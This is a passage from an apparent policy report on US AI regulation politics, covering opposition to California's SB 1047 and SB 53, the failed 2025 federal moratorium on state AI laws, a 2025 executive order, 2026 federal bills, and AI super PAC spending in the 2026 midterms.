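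The longest list of SB 53's opponents had nine names, down from 21 for SB 1047 in June 2024. All nine had also been on the SB 1047 list. The 12 no longer listed included the National Federation of Independent Business, the software industry's SIIA and the Flasher Barricade Association. Four groups that had opposed SB 1047 outright, including the California Chamber and TechNet, opposed SB 53 only conditionally, while the Business Software Alliance moved from conditional to outright opposition.

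SB 53 also drew more support than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it. Oakland Privacy, which would have supported SB 1047 only with amendments, supported SB 53 as written. The University of California, where some faculty and students had campaigned against SB 1047, also supported SB 53.

### Which objections were conditional

Opponents stopped objecting to perjury charges, customer checks and the shutdown duty once those provisions were gone, so these were conditional objections that Wiener could meet. The complaint about liability for misuse became much narrower. In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked only for a statement that a developer's duties did not extend to models that others had substantially modified.

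They also wanted better protection for trade secrets, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They complained that a company might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error, though this was the maximum and the amount had to depend on the violation's severity. A legislator could have granted most of these requests without abandoning the bill. But the three groups wrote after the September amendments had removed the audits and cut the penalties, and they still withheld their support.

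The opponents' objections to the bills' thresholds were harder to satisfy. In 2024 the California Chamber complained that SB 1047 judged models by size. In 2025 it complained that SB 53 exempted small companies, and cited DeepSeek, the Chinese startup, as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. Newsom's working group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics. Andreessen Horowitz, however, thought a revenue threshold was the best way to spare startups. Covering small developers would have met the Chamber's objection but angered the investors, so no threshold could have satisfied both.

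Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 with arguments that would apply to almost any frontier safety rule. It called the risks hypothetical, the definitions vague and the paperwork too heavy for startups, and predicted that developers would leave the state. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the September text. Its concern for startups was misplaced too, because the full disclosure duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The group had raised similar objections to SB 1047, a far stronger bill.

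The smaller opposition does not prove that the missing groups approved of SB 53. Some may have thought the bill too weak to be worth fighting, and the committee warned that others might not have had time to update their positions. Several things besides the text had also changed:

- Newsom's own advisers, including Li, had recommended rules of this kind, which made it harder to call them unscientific.
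- Trump had cancelled the Biden order that opponents said SB 1047 would duplicate. Anthropic still preferred a federal law but told the committee that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".
- Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 would cost them less than a law requiring something new.

Opponents also had less reason to spend money in Sacramento because some of them were trying to persuade Congress to block state AI laws, which would have stopped SB 53 and every bill like it at once.

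## How federal preemption divided the opponents of regulation

In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, and groups that had objected to SB 1047 together took opposite sides. Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) disliked that bill but still wanted other AI laws, which federal preemption also put at risk. The version that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have blocked state frontier safety rules for ten years, along with many state rules on discrimination, children's safety, deepfakes and privacy. Large companies, investors and free-market think tanks supported it. Civil-liberties groups, AI ethics critics and Mozilla opposed it, as did the sponsors of SB 1047 and populist Republicans who distrusted large technology companies.

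### What the 2025 moratorium would have blocked

Republicans put the moratorium in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's tax and spending package. The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The text barred states and cities from regulating any of three things, whose definitions Frazier and Thierer set out in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025):

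- AI models
- AI systems, meaning any data system, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI
- automated decision systems, meaning any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so replaces or materially influences a human decision.

The definition of automated decision systems would cover a formula that ranks loan applicants, so the moratorium reached far beyond frontier models.

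States could still have enforced laws that carried criminal penalties, made AI easier to deploy, or treated AI like other systems that do a comparable job. A general ban on discrimination in hiring would have survived because it applies whether a person or a program picks the candidates, but a duty to test hiring software for bias would not have. Frontier safety rules would also have been blocked, since they apply only to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) cited SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of what Congress would be ruling out.

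The House text would also have blocked some deepfake laws, because they let victims sue instead of making the conduct a crime. A document from the Senate Commerce Committee lists laws in Washington and Montana that let election candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes. Writing for the AI Now Institute, Kak and Myers-West counted laws against pornographic deepfakes in two-thirds of the states and laws against deceptive AI-generated election material in half. The House text would have exempted any of these laws that imposed criminal penalties.

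Opponents of the moratorium sometimes exaggerated its reach. In Demand Progress' joint letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), about 140 organisations called it a "total immunity provision" and warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable. People could still have sued such a company for fraud or negligence under general law.

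But it was hard to tell which laws would survive, and Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that the text did not define "regulating". They advised a state worried about AI in lending to strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems instead of singling out AI. That would probably not have worked, because the moratorium also covered automated decision systems.

### The case for one national rule

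A model is the same product everywhere, so a developer with customers in every state has to satisfy every state's rules. If one state is much stricter than the others, its legislature in effect sets policy for the whole country. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states.

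The investors' argument about fixed costs is also stronger against fifty laws than it was against SB 1047. If every state required its own $1 million audit, the total of $50 million would hardly matter to Google, but it would add 50% to the computing cost of the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered. Frazier and Thierer reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states.

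Frazier and Thierer also cited precedents in which Congress overrode state rules without writing new federal ones. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, in 1996 it removed state barriers to competition in telecommunications, and in 1998 it blocked discriminatory taxes on internet commerce.

Bullock (2025), a lawyer, agreed in *AI Federalism* that the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier AI, because its development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He also agreed that premature state rules can be hard to undo. But he found no precedent for overriding so many kinds of state law without replacing them. The 1978 act overrode only state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", so states kept their laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. Congress overrode state rules on medical devices more broadly, but replaced them with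 a detailed system of federal regulation.

Bullock doubted that anyone could divide responsibility for a new technology in advance. Americans began using electricity at home in the 1880s, but Congress did not settle who would regulate interstate wholesale power until 1935, after decades of experience and several court cases. He also thought the number of bills was misleading, because most would fail and the AI laws already in force placed no significant burden on developers.

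He proposed matching preemption to whatever federal rules replaced the state ones. If Congress required frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and protect whistleblowers, it could override state laws on those subjects but should leave laws on self-driving cars alone. On this view, the case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models, which companies build once and sell everywhere. It is weaker for rules on how a local employer or landlord uses software, but the moratorium covered those too.

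### Who took which side

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology advisers, also supported it. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that opposed the moratorium, wrote that Google, Meta and OpenAI had pushed for federal policy that would protect them from state rules. In June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent Congress a letter of support on behalf of hundreds of businesses, the AI Now Institute reports. Frazier and Thierer named venture capital firms and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, among the supporters of preemption.

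Anthropic was an exception among the large developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt when AI was changing so fast.

Nonprofit groups that had taken different positions on SB 1047 signed the joint letter of 19 May together. Encode had co-sponsored the bill, while Mozilla had asked Governor Newsom nine months before the letter to "pursue alternatives" to it. The other signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Data & Society and several unions. They listed harms ranging from unfair rents to cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, covering the concerns of both AI ethics critics and safety advocates in the same sentence.

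In March 2024 Mozilla, CDT, Public Knowledge and the National Fair Housing Alliance joined R Street, the think tank where Thierer works, in asking the Commerce Department to protect open models. All four later signed the letter against the moratorium, while R Street campaigned for the moratorium. Whether to protect open models was a separate question from whether a state should be able to regulate hiring software.

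Two days after the joint letter, the child-safety group Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it, Encode and two other groups had led 77 organisations in asking Congress to reject the provision. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, collected more than 50 signatures for its own letter to the Senate.

EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and AI Now did not sign the letter of 19 May, but each opposed the moratorium separately. EFF said that it "supports some bills to regulate AI and opposes others", but that blocking all of them would favour companies. It also thought Congress was too slow to replace the states. It defended Colorado's law on AI in important decisions, while calling it far from perfect. The ACLU warned that the moratorium would weaken protection against discrimination in housing, credit and jobs and stop states from dealing with deepfakes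 and chatbots. AI Now's Kak and Myers-West rejected the industry's complaint about a burdensome patchwork of state laws and wrote that states were "just tinkering at the edges of the problem".

The table compares positions on SB 1047 with positions on the moratorium.

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | Moratorium in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Microsoft | Opposed | Supported |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Supported |
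| R Street Institute | Opposed | Supported |
| Mozilla | Asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives" | Opposed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | "Support if amended" | Opposed |
| AI Now and DAIR | Not among the registered opponents | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Opposed |
| Encode | Co-sponsored | Opposed |

### The split among conservatives

Republicans were divided too. WPLN reports that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led a letter of opposition from most Republican governors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. The governors objected that Congress was "burying" the provision in a budget bill without proper public debate.

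They had an obvious interest in protecting state power, but other conservatives opposed the moratorium for different reasons. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, thought it would override states' efforts to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses". The Institute for Family Studies worried about its effect on laws against AI-generated pornography, including child pornography, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. In *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, an article for Fox News, Cochrane (2025) defended what he called "commonsense safeguards".

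R Street and Heritage are both on the right, but R Street mainly fears that government will hold back technology, while Heritage also fears what technology companies do to families. These concerns conflicted over laws that conservative states had passed, though they had not conflicted over SB 1047, a California bill about AI catastrophes.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also objected. Engadget's *House passes budget bill that inexplicably bans state AI regulations* quotes his worry that the ban could "tamp down on people's efforts" to deal with AI's problems. Hawley had tried to ban trade in AI technology with China, but his fear of China did not lead him to support deregulation at home. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, used his *War Room* show to campaign against the ban on state regulations with Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer.

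### The failed compromise and the Senate vote

Senate rules keep provisions that have little to do with the budget out of budget bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he first proposed barring states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme, then limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said states could still lose all their broadband money. In a memo quoted by Tech Policy Press, Cruz defended the condition as a way to stop money going to states that were "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation".

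Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the main Republican critics of the moratorium. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on online child safety, sexual abuse material and people's names, voices and likenesses. R Street welcomed the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*.

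The exemptions covered a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act aims almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They concluded that the deal would probably not protect the law Blackburn most wanted to save. Even if a court disagreed, companies could still sue, and the states would have to defend each law separately.

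The compromise did not win over the other critics. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects objections from the ACLU, EFF, Common Sense Media, Americans for Responsible Innovation, unions and songwriters. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, thought the new text was worse than the original in one respect, because it could stop courts from applying even long-established common law to AI companies. Bannon and Davis said lobbyists had put in a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Most of these groups shared no other policy with Bannon. The release is weak evidence that they coordinated with him, since Democratic committee staff compiled the statements.

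Blackburn withdrew from the deal, as her office confirmed to Axios (2025), and co-sponsored an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Democrats were united against it, and the Republican majority was so small that a few dissenters could defeat it (The Markup, 2025). Once its supporters knew they would lose, they had little reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attributes the defeat to how Republicans wrote the provision to fit a budget bill, rather than to near-unanimous opposition to preemption.

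Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others, PBS News reports. He did not mention the Republican governors, legislators and attorneys general who had opposed him. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, celebrated by writing that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now".

### The defence bill and the executive order

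Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. They had not published a text when the new campaign began. A leaked draft showed that the White House was also preparing an executive order.

The earlier opponents objected to both plans. EFF told Congress that its objections applied equally to the defence bill, a separate bill or an order, and that preemption would serve "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". A letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, objected that the planned order would use federal money to coerce states. In *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, AI Now urged state legislators to keep speaking out. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2024 letter in favour of open models, published an essay against preemption, *Against the Federal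 Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. It credits public opposition, including from Republican state leaders, with blocking the attempt.

On 11 December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order that Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly helped to shape. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and on a funding condition that revived Cruz's idea without a vote in Congress. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to ArentFox Schiff's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*. It also restricted broadband funding for states that did not comply with a national policy, according to the summary of the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

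The national standard that Trump wanted would still leave some subjects to the states. The law firm Moore & Van Allen lists child safety, data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The exception for child safety addressed one of the complaints that had turned Republicans against the moratorium. The order did not exempt rules against discrimination, and it directed officials to look for state laws that required "ideological bias". The order therefore gave populist conservatives more of what they wanted than it gave civil-rights groups, which might have weakened the alliance between them. Groups that opposed preemption in principle, such as EFF, had no reason to change their minds.

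### The federal bills of 2026

Outside a budget bill, preemption needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Bullock calculated that Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats. He expected any serious proposal to offer federal AI rules in exchange, and the main proposals of 2026 did. Preemption in 2025 would have taken state laws away from safety advocates without giving them anything in return, but now they might get a national safety law.

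Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft, released on 4 June 2026, was the first big test. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page "Great American AI Act" that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. That was more often than SB 1047 had demanded. The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

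Its preemption was narrower than the moratorium's, because it would have lasted three years instead of ten and, according to Law360, covered only laws on developing AI models. This was closer to Bullock's proposal, but unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats still rejected it within hours. The ACLU argued that it could block "anything from privacy regulations to antidiscrimination requirements to AI safety laws" when these applied to developers. This is plausible, since a rule requiring a developer to remove bias from a model regulates the model's development. Laws on how employers use finished models would have been less likely to be preempted than under the moratorium.

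In September Senate negotiators considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from congressional aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators were Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Under their plan, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

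A year earlier, Cruz had wanted to remove state laws without replacing them. The plan he was now discussing would give the government more direct power over releases than SB 1047, under which California's Attorney General would have had to ask a court to stop a dangerous model. If he supports the plan, he will have accepted a rule that a16z, R Street and most other opponents of SB 1047 rejected.

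### How long the new alliances lasted

The organisations that signed the May 2025 letter wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the budget bill but were united against the moratorium. AI Now expected "unconventional alliances" but warned against compromising on longer-term aims. It welcomed Amodei's opposition to the moratorium and agreed with him that AI companies should disclose more. But it also wanted outright bans on the worst uses of AI, limits on how companies use personal data and stronger antitrust enforcement.

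Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate by then at Encode, said he would gladly accept preemption if Congress passed a strong AI safety law first, but he argued that the moratorium would take away the states' leverage over AI companies. A civil-rights group might be worse off under the deal Calvin would accept if a strong federal law on catastrophic risk also removed state rules on discrimination.

In June 2026, both sides disliked Obernolte and Trahan's draft, but for different reasons. The ACLU objected to taking power from the states, while the safety group in Roll Call's report thought the draft too weak on safety. A tougher federal law might satisfy the safety group but not the ACLU. They still had reason to work together, and Americans for Responsible Innovation hosted a press conference at which the law professor Zephyr Teachout called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime". The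 event, covered in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), suggests that their cooperation on preemption lasted at least a year.

The moratorium's opponents have only sometimes agreed on other subjects. Encode and Economic Security California Action, whose national affiliate had signed the May letter, sponsored California's SB 53 together. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's proposal for federal testing of advanced models was also closer to the safety advocates' agenda than to that of most Republicans. But in June 2026 EFF, which had defended states' right to regulate AI, opposed a California bill on training data, and in July Mozilla joined Andreessen Horowitz and Meta in defending open-weight models. These positions were consistent with EFF's and Mozilla's opposition to the moratorium, because both groups had wanted to keep state regulation possible but had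 not promised to support whatever the states passed.

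## Who paid for the 2026 election campaign

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, some of the moratorium's supporters set up a super PAC to influence who would sit in the next Congress. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and these reports show which opponents of AI regulation paid for a national campaign. Nearly all the money disclosed came from two investors and a married couple.

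### Leading the Future

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes the launch of the fund, Leading the Future, in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a conservative consulting firm. They said they would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain "global AI superiority", and politicians who supported them. They wanted a single national framework for AI.

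Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z had helped fund. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against a few critics of cryptocurrency and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Congress later passed a major cryptocurrency bill, and Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists four affiliates:

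- Think Big, a super PAC for Democratic races
- American Mission, a super PAC for Republican races
- Building the Future, a super PAC that began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026
- Build American AI, the nonprofit that paid influencers to warn about China. It campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to disclose its donors.

Leading the Future told reporters that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By late November 2026, Citation Needed had found only $80.8 million in disclosed contributions to the network's super PACs. The rest may be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI that nobody outside the network can check.

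Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Together, the four supplied about 93 percent of the disclosed money. All $25 million that the lead super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, a16z. Smaller donors included the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047.

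The recipients of the money are harder to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for services including advertising and consulting. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that the arrangement hides the firms that did the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC had too few members to rule on the complaint.

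### Which opponents of SB 1047 took part

No open-source organisation, university or civil-liberties group appears among the donors that Citation Needed lists. Their absence is limited evidence of a split, because American tax law bars charities such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation from supporting or opposing candidates. But many of these groups had opposed the moratorium, so they had little reason to help a network that wanted to override state laws.

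Donors other than the main four, including any trade associations and large companies, gave less than $6 million in total. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that technology and AI companies had put $60 million into the midterms by the end of March, $50 million of it through Leading the Future. These figures appear to count the investors' gifts as corporate money.

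Meta paid for its own committees and focused on the states. According to the website *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, Meta had put $45 million into one committee and $20 million into another for California, but neither had spent anything by June. Two other Meta committees had spent $1.9 million in Texas and Illinois. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that Google and Meta also backed a super PAC for California's legislative races. David Sacks supported a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

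By 2026 the investors were the best-organised opponents of frontier safety rules in national elections, and their main partner was OpenAI's president. In 2024 a16z had complained that large AI companies would use regulation to keep startups out, but its founders were now paying for a campaign with an executive of one of the largest.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded a rival network. It consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democratic races), and Defending Our Values (for Republican races).

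In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. Anthropic said it wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, controls on chip exports, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Five months later it gave another $20 million and argued that transparency was no longer enough. It now wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

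Anthropic does not allow Public First Action to use either gift to influence the election of a candidate. The nonprofit still sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It could do this without breaking Anthropic's condition because it had other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that only $20 million of the $80 million had come from Anthropic by the end of June. But Anthropic's gifts probably helped the super PACs indirectly, since a nonprofit with $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on elections.

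Most of those other donors are secret, so Public First is no more transparent than its opponent. Citation Needed's *Public First* attributes about $3.2 million in disclosed gifts to people who work at Anthropic, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. It also lists $500,000 under the University of California and $250,000 under Google DeepMind, which are probably the donors' employers. If so, the only money from university employees on either list went to the side that wanted more regulation.

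Anthropic wrote that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, but critics suspect that they would also help its business. White told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic could have both principled and commercial motives, just as a16z's founders have both ideological and financial ones.

The networks' stated policies were more similar than their advertising suggested. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), both accepted some safeguards and wanted to protect children online. Vlasto denied opposing all state laws, and Carson said preemption would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach. The networks differed mainly over how much regulation Congress should enact in exchange for overriding state laws.

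### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

Leading the Future attacked Bores first. By February it had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the primary on 23 June, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against him and Public First about $13.2 million for him. The $21.3 million total was 42 percent of the two networks' spending on primaries, based on figures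 in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen paid for a separate super PAC that spent nearly $2 million to support Bores.

An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Elsewhere, Leading the Future often campaigned on subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the group's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that an advertisement for Gober did not explicitly mention AI and came closest in saying that investment in technology would help to "defeat China". A victory for Gober or McAdams is therefore little evidence of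 what voters thought about AI regulation.

Leading the Future defeated Bores, the RAISE Act's best-known sponsor, but he came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had co-sponsored the law and supported a moratorium on new data centres. The network opposed Bores largely because he had wanted a tougher version of the law. It came to accept the final version after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties.

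Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that Vlasto, asked about the result, said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin's explanation is plausible, but $13.2 million of favourable advertising must also have raised Bores's profile, and nobody can separate the two effects.

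Before the vote, White had suggested that the spending was really aimed at other politicians, who might avoid AI regulation if they saw how it hurt Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was not deterred. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate on the same day as the Bores vote.

### Win rates and safe seats

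By early July, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of 26 completed primaries, and those backed by Public First had won 10 of 11. A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway, so only the races that either side could have won can show whether its money changes results.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separates Fairshake's competitive races from those in which it backed a favourite. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its win rate was 91 percent overall and 56 percent in competitive races. For general elections, White's tracker counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or thought it only leaned towards one party.

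Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

### The results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate contests over the whole election cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which uses White's data. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports a more widely quoted result, that the industry's side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That result does not measure AI spending alone because it includes cryptocurrency money, and Fairshake and its allies spent all of the $64 million behind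 the largest loss, in Ohio.

The table lists seven close races in which at least one of the two AI networks spent money. It combines figures from Sataua, White and Citation Needed, and includes spending in the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D), 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts, 50.3% to 43.7% |
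| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $860,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D), 51.5% to 45.7% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $510,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | – | Don Davis (D), 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
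| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. A candidate's party mattered more than which network paid. Of the six Republicans either network supported, only Ricketts won, while Democrats won both races in which a network's money helped them. In Florida, where the networks took opposite sides, the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support.

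### Data centres and a Democratic year

Any Republican in a close race was at a disadvantage that night. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, estimated that the national mood was a little over four points more favorable to Democrats than public information had suggested. Graham lost South Carolina by 4.4 points, so that difference could account for nearly all of her margin.

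Anger over data centres probably hurt Graham too. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline", and one of the super PACs supporting her existed to help candidates who favoured data centres. On the same day, voters around the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But in Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore beat a Republican challenger who had made his position on a huge local data centre central to her campaign.

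Opposition to a data centre is also poor evidence of support for frontier safety rules. Someone who worries about how much water a local project will use may have no opinion on whether OpenAI should publish a safety protocol. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger regulation, commissioned a poll in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. It found that about three-quarters of likely voters would be less inclined to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. The question was about the source of the money, so the result doesn't show which AI laws those voters wanted.

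Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did get a poor return on its largest investment in a competitive race. But Bores, the candidate Public First spent the most on, had lost, and so did most of the Republicans it backed in close November races. Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of Leading the Future's main donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

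Leading the Future had described its aim differently in July, when its spokesman Jesse Hunt said its resources would help to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, money spent on safe seats is not wasted, because a grateful member from a safe district has the same vote on preemption as one from a marginal district. The network had just over $20 million left after the election. But half of the $37.3 million it spent on congressional races had supported Republicans, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress.
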